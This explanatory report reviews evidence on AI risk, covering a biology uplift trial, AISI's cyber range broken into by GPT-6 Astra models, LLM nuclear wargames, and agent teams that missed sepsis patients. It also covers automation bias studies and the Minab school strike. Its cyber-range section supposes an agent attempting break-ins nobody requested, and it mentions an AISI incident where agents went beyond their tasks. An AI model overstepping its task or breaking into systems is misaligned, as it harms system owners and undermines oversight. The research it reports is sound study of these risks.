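In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory whether LLMs help novices with biology work, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

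Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The statistical range includes effects as different as AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it and AI multiplying that rate by 2.6. At the upper end, AI would raise success from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, which would be alarming.

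Other measures in the trial point to modest help. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed an analysis combining all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, although the uncertainty range again included no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

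Studies of desk work can show a much larger effect than studies of laboratory work. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The difference between desk and laboratory results makes sense if the hard part of laboratory work is manual skill, or noticing that something has gone wrong. A government that looked only at desk studies could overestimate the danger from novices.

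The laboratory trial does not offer reassurance about 2027, though, because it used models from mid-2025 and tested only beginners working alone. A trained biologist with bad intentions already has the laboratory skills and may benefit more from the help AI gives with desk work.

### A network with no planted way in

Hacking happens entirely on a computer, so a lack of manual skill doesn't stop attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, this one contained no weak path for the models to find.

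Each model began with a computer on the network and no login details for the company's systems. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. It received no other guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give the results:

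| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms. One set of Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

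The builders had also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This weakens the result but does not fully explain it, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time.

AISI thinks the models could also have performed better with improved supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent. The range test measured what the systems can do alone. It did not measure how much they would help a human attacker, so strictly speaking it was not an uplift trial.

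Progress has also been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier and much weaker range, and AISI recorded that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. As of September, some targets were still beyond these systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "elite" ones.

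AI does not yet seem to have given actual criminals the kind of original research that the two Astra models did on the range. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the agency says that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and that their tools give them no capability a typical attacker would lack. Many use cheap models that anyone can download. AI has made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

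That could change fairly soon. AISI estimates that recent downloadable models match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will become free to download between January and April 2027, and its users will be able to remove its safeguards.

### Why one capability feeds both dangers

The range result is relevant to both misuse and misalignment. A criminal could give a model the same one-line objective that AISI did, and an agent that nobody had told to attack anything would need the same skill if it tried to break into a system that blocked its goal. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability also applies regardless of who wants the attack. One way a model can qualify is by being able to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

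Invented figures can illustrate what this means for the two sources of risk. Suppose a model succeeds in half the break-ins it attempts. Criminals ask it for 1,000 break-ins a year and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of these requests, which leaves ten attempts and five successful break-ins on average. The model also performs a million ordinary tasks, and in five of them it attempts a break-in that nobody wanted, which leads to another 2.5 successful break-ins on average. A new version that always succeeds would double the break-ins from criminal requests to ten and those from ordinary tasks to five.

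Identity checks address only the ten deliberate break-ins, and training the model to stay within its task addresses only the other five. Security staff who notice an intruder would help with all fifteen, as would a decision not to release the new version. These shared remedies are a reason to take capability tests seriously, even for someone undecided between the people-first and machine-first arguments.

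### Language models as national leaders

Most experiments on military judgement have been games. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), had models run eight invented countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and the scenarios were simple.

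*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. They had 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and only the player whose action had changed knew this. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level.

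| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear weapons used | All-out attack threatened | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games. The rate of nuclear use was lower, though still remarkably high. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

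Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against its own copy, so 7 per cent in the last column is a single game. Two of the three full nuclear wars were GPT-5.2's, and both happened because an accident rule that Payne wrote raised its choice to the maximum. The rule could do this only because GPT-5.2's choices were already extreme. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

A bigger objection is that these were games with winners, so a player facing certain defeat on the final turn lost nothing more by launching missiles. Real leaders would still have their cities, their families and their own lives to lose. Payne compares the models with history, but a fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues made a similar comparison with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.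 By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. This finding supports the general worry, but not Payne's particular percentages.

Playing a president is also very different from advising one. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A model that leans towards escalation could still do harm as an adviser if the people reading its advice are inclined to trust it. Finding out how readily people trust machines requires experiments on people rather than on models.

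The most useful finding, I think it fair to say on the numbers, is about deadlines.

In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a time limit, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the games. Payne notes that the games with time limits also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Even so, a defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a time limit would have concluded that it seldom used nuclear weapons.

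### The same model in a different team

Payne's results with deadlines suggest that behaviour depends on the situation as well as the model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 a patient. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending.

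The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The drop was about 35 points with two other recent models, and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. But more capable models did not always have larger drops. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points.

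Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

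Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did giving them a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of caught sepsis cases by about 26 percentage points on average, although the effect varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

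The experiment is limited because all five models were Anthropic's and the researchers built the conflict between safety and cost into the tasks. A team that missed more patients also saved more money, which was half of what its instructions asked for. But the comparison holds the model fixed, so much of what an observer would call the machine's behaviour came from how someone had organised the work, which a company deploying the model can change without retraining it. The model also matters, since the same team structure lowered Mythos Preview's score by 59 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by only 5.

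A general instruction to stick to the assigned task might have prevented AISI's incident, in which agents caused trouble by going beyond theirs. The same instruction would probably have made the sepsis team's problem worse, because it arose from programmers staying within their tasks. A safety lead avoids some of this conflict because only that agent, and not the other seven programmers, has permission to step outside its own part of the work.

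## Experiments on human error when people rely on AI

People often leave problems for machines to solve, much as the agents in the sepsis experiment left them for one another. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, first in flight simulators and more recently with doctors and army cadets. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A dispatcher makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by sending an ambulance to Mill Street on the emergency tool's advice when the caller has just said Hill Street. She makes an error of omission if the tool shows no warning about a stroke and she overlooks symptoms that she would have noticed without the tool.

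She can make either mistake without being lazy. Suppose she needs two minutes to check one of the tool's recommendations. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, she finds an error for every 40 minutes of checking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error takes about 33 hours of checking, while other callers wait. Most people in her position would check less, and this would do no harm on nearly every call, but she probably won't be looking for the rare error when it comes.

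Experiments broadly support this account. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and beginners become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites another review, which found that people made more of these errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

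### The flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simple flying task on a computer, which included pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six.

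Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students followed the aid's false instructions about 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it did not. Removing the aid would therefore have been a mistake if all errors were equally bad, but it could have been right if one of those 12 events was an engine fire and the other 88 were routine.

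In a simulated flight, professional pilots received a false alert of an engine fire, and nearly all of them shut down the engine without confirmation from the five other indicators available to them. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such an alert was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

### Nine countries and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) investigated whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most of their answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm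 or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

After advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with more confidence in their own ability also switched less often. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

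These percentages count every change of mind, whether the algorithm led someone to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer. Few participants had an extensive background in AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The results are good evidence that a little familiarity with AI makes people easier to persuade, but much weaker evidence that experts rely on it to the right degree.

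### Cadets, soldiers and the opposite error

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the public followed wrong AI advice about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. These figures allow for the cadets' greater initial skill at the task. West Point's training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference. Timing may also explain it, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people learned about chatbots' mistakes in between.

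People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45 per cent of the public's, which makes it far more common than automation bias. These figures seem too high, because the analysis appears to count nearly all trials with AI advice, including those where the cadet had already given the right answer and so agreed with the algorithm. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, there should have been about 524 such trials, and the analysis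 includes 516.

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt a real AI targeting system. It was a decision-support system, meaning that the software gathers information or makes recommendations while a person formally decides. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study.

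This result does not show that soldiers check targets well. A soldier who approved 95 per cent of the human officers' targets and 90 per cent of the software's would prefer the humans' targets but still approve almost everything.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched short films through the sights of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an AI system would add, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. But the researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could often see whether the person on screen held a rifle or a camera, whereas an analyst who receives a list of coordinates has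 much less information to judge by.

### Doctors and language models

Unlike the cockpit aid, a language model can give reasons and sources for its advice. Most of the recent experiments on how professionals respond to such advice involve doctors.

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The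 trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors do worse with flawed ChatGPT recommendations than with no AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then decide again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When they were wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer 36 per cent of the time.

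The sources had a strong effect when the model was wrong and the doctor's first answer was right. Doctors who thought no source supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The doctors also judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

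Explanations may not cure automation bias, and they can make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a photograph of the building might help someone reviewing a proposed target to check the AI's recommendation, while three pages of plausible reasoning might only make the recommendation look better.

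Some doctors have gained surprisingly little from good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A 2026 trial found a real improvement from AI help, but, as *AI Consilium* notes, doctors with AI still did not automatically beat AI alone.

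Time pressure may make people less accurate when they use AI advice, even if it doesn't make them defer to the AI more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and corrected a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

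### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of these 50 errors misses 10 a day but prevents 40, which is a good reason to employ one.

Now suppose a commander wants the same list approved in a quarter of the time, and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent. Then 35 errors get through, although the software is just as accurate as before and a human still approves every recommendation. A better version of the software might not make up for this:

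| Wrong recommendations a day | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |

If the improved software makes 20 errors a day but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30 per cent of them, 14 errors get through, compared with 10 when careful reviewers checked the worse version.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they reject 10 per cent of the 950 made each day, they lose 95 while catching at most 40 errors. That could still be worthwhile if a rejection means an hour's delay and an error means a missile hitting the wrong building, but not if the recommendations are warnings of incoming rockets.

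A catch rate of 30 per cent is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 45.5 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, down from 82.3 per cent when it was correct. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Reviewers in the example would miss 27 of the 50 errors if they performed like the very experienced radiologists, and 40 if they performed like the inexperienced ones.

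When Skitka tested crews of two in a later experiment, they made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Two reviewers who each caught 30 per cent of the errors independently would miss about 25 of the 50 instead of 35, but the judgements of two people who trust the same screen are not independent.

### Careless people or a predictable failure

These results can be read as failures by the person, since the dispatcher heard "Hill Street" and the students could see the gauges, or as failures that the interface and workload made predictable. A supervisor may reasonably ask what went wrong with an analyst if only one in fifty accepts an absurd recommendation, but replacing a pilot won't help when nearly every pilot shuts down the engine.

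Urging people to check works badly. In Skitka's later experiment, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on errors of omission.

Changing the task can help more. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. The software's designer decides how much effort a correction takes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a colour-coded warning light and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy on 72 doctors who faced planted errors. Doctors who saw the light and note scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.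 The light's colour came from the ratings of three other language models, so it gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a reminder to pay attention.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. However, this takes more time, and organisations often buy such systems to save time.

People differ considerably in how readily they follow bad automated advice. In the 1999 experiment, 23 per cent of the students with the aid obeyed all six false instructions, and one student obeyed none. Experienced radiologists were better than inexperienced ones at resisting bad suggestions. A reviewer who approved a bad recommendation despite having plenty of time and clear contrary evidence deserves some of the blame.

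On balance, the explanation that stresses interface and workload has more support, because large numbers of competent people make the same mistake under the same conditions. Many of these errors therefore result partly from deployment decisions, such as how many recommendations each reviewer must handle in an hour. Similarly, when an army's standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the bad results to decisions higher up in the organisation, not to the individual operator's bias.

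### From the laboratory to combat

Laboratory tasks could exaggerate or understate the problem in war. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they were simply adopting a language model's assessments. Soldiers who know a mistake could kill a family may also check an AI's output more carefully than students earning course credit.

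Experimenters plant far more errors than a working system should make. The aid in the 1999 experiment was wrong or silent on 12 per cent of events, and half of the recommendations to one group of doctors in Pakistan contained errors. Researchers would need about 30,000 decisions to observe even 30 mistakes by a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times. People reviewing such a system's output might be much less watchful than any participant in these experiments. They might also be exhausted, frightened or angry, and an enemy might be feeding the system false data.

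Most of the military experiments also leave out errors of omission. The West Point task could not measure them because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. A related problem arises when software removes options before anyone sees them, which leaves even a careful commander with nothing to compare the system's recommendation with. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

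Short experiments, such as one in which each participant judges ten aircraft, also do not reproduce the volume of work that reviewers could face. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Reviewers would then receive as many targets every two days as they used to receive in a year.

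## Military cases: AI-assisted intelligence and targeting

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had begun closing about half an hour earlier because of the war, and teachers had stayed to hand the children over to their parents. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American planners apparently still treated it as part of the base.

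In March, people mostly blamed the strike on old data and the analysts who should have noticed that it was old. In July they blamed commanders who were in a hurry, and in September they put some of the blame on AI.

### Who counted the dead

Published death tolls range from 149 to 182, and most come from Iranian officials or state media. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, probably made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

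KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story from March, has the highest figure. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a figure that Iranian authorities gave to *The New York Times*. The table's figure for the United Nations (UN) is the death toll from two American strikes minus the deaths in the city of Lamerd. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, a UN mission counted at least 178 civilians dead in the two strikes, 22 of them in Lamerd.

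| Who supplied the figure | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 students |
| Iranian state media, through CNN | March | 182 (168 children, 14 adults) |
| Iranian authorities, to *The New York Times* | March | At least 175 |
| Prosecutor of Minab county | April | 156, down from 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | At least 156 |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 |

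The total fell as identification improved. At first, about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified, and many families had to wait for DNA tests, so some victims may have been listed twice in the early counts. The figure of 182 may contain a simpler mistake, because it adds 14 adults to 168 children, whereas the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for all victims. His own count of 156 consists of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.

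### March: old data and human reviewers

Human Rights Watch relayed the first detailed explanation on 12 March. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The New York Times (2026) reported that the data may have been old because the DIA had long paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. The newspaper also reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame.

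A week later, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists.

According to the experts Albergotti consulted, the base was a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance. It was probably on a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this.

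Under that procedure, the software looks for changes only after a human becomes suspicious, but a reviewer who has only the old information has little reason to be suspicious. Albergotti's sources may well be right that analysts made the mistake, but someone also decided to make the automatic comparison optional.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The software at the centre of the argument is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 and used AI to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The present system does much more, and the process of planning a strike with it goes roughly like this:

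1. Analysts at the DIA and at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite imagery, enter sites in a target database, often years in advance.
2. Maven combines these entries with data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports.
3. A planner asks for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, and ranks it by strategic importance, distance or the chance of destroying each one.
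4. The software helps to match targets with weapons and works out details such as fuel.
5. After an attack, it reviews the damage reports and can propose what to do next.

In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that several layers of oversight apply when analysts first designate a building in the database, but that the entry might then go unchecked until a commander is considering a strike. An entry can therefore become wrong without anyone making a new mistake, because a navy moves out of a building and a school moves in.

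Language models are also involved. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024. Albergotti says it is used to scan and summarise documents. *The New York Times* reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Planners can also use it to draw lists from the database, which is different from deciding that a building belongs in the database.

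Maven is classed as a decision-support system because a person formally approves each strike. The name covers a database that people filled in, a map on which planners click and drag, image-recognition software and a language model. A writer who says that Maven caused the strike and another who says that AI did not could both be right, if the first means the database and the second means the models.

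Maven's involvement does little to explain the strike on the school in Minab. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it was involved in this strike and also in thousands that hit what the planners meant to hit. An explanation has to include something that was different about Minab, or at least about the targets with old records.

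### July: the warnings

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) recounts a July CNN report in which three sources said that senior military officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. This makes the story of inattentive analysts look incomplete. In a second story, carried by Egypt Independent, CNN reported that the warnings were in critical databases and concerned potential targets in Iran for which the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

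The *Los Angeles Times* reported a separate warning. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database. At least one other intelligence database was also not connected to the target database.

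The commanders never saw the warning about this particular building. By CNN's account, they did see the other warnings, which were about the age of the intelligence in general, and carried on. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter on 24 July asking why the Pentagon "ignored" the analyst's concerns. That word is fair for the institution as a whole, but it implies that someone read the note and dismissed it, whereas the newspaper's account suggests that the problem was more the system's design than a reader's callousness.

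The 2019 note also undermines part of Semafor's account. Albergotti wrote that analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the targeting database. The second explanation now looks much closer to the truth. An analyst caught the error seven years before it killed anyone, but the organisation had no reliable way of passing the discovery on. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about the year of the analyst's note. The changes might have been visible even in those old images to someone looking for them.

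### September: an unreleased review and a UN finding

Bloomberg's investigation in September cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that the government has not released. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigation listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, whereas Semafor's headline in March had said AI was not to blame. Bloomberg mainly added causes to those already known, but anyone who read only the headlines would think the evidence had reversed.

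"Overreliance on AI" could mean at least three things. Reviewers may have accepted a wrong answer from the software, which would be automation bias. They may have assumed that the software had checked whether the record was current, though no one had asked it to. Or the Pentagon may have used software to do the work of people it no longer employed. Erfan's paraphrase, about relying on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours, fits the last meaning best but does not exclude the others. In the first case, the software would be at fault as well as the reviewers, while in the last it might have done everything its makers promised.

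| Reported cause | Who could have prevented it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's tool had no link to the target database | Officials who chose and ran the systems | Deployment decision |
| Reviewers left the old entry unchanged | Analysts | Human error |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders | Deployment decision |
| Pentagon cut staff | Pentagon leaders | Deployment decision |
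| Overreliance on AI | Depends on the meaning | Unclear |

Albergotti's experts thought that planners would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. If so, a working link between the two tools or one alert reviewer would probably have saved the children. But both remedies depend on somebody noticing this particular building. Commanders who insisted on fresh checks wherever a warning appeared could also have caught other stale entries, including ones that no analyst had noticed. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed warnings are therefore the most important item in the table.

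The UN mission reached a similar view of the American decision, though in legal terms. The UN Human Rights Council first appointed the mission's independent experts in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes, Tehran crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story of 17 September, reports their main findings. The experts had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. They found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base.

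The mission found that failing to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". On the legal scale that Krueger borrowed for AI disasters, this is recklessness, two steps worse than an accident. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" intentionally attacked a girls' school. That could be true even if the mission's finding is correct, since recklessness does not require intent.

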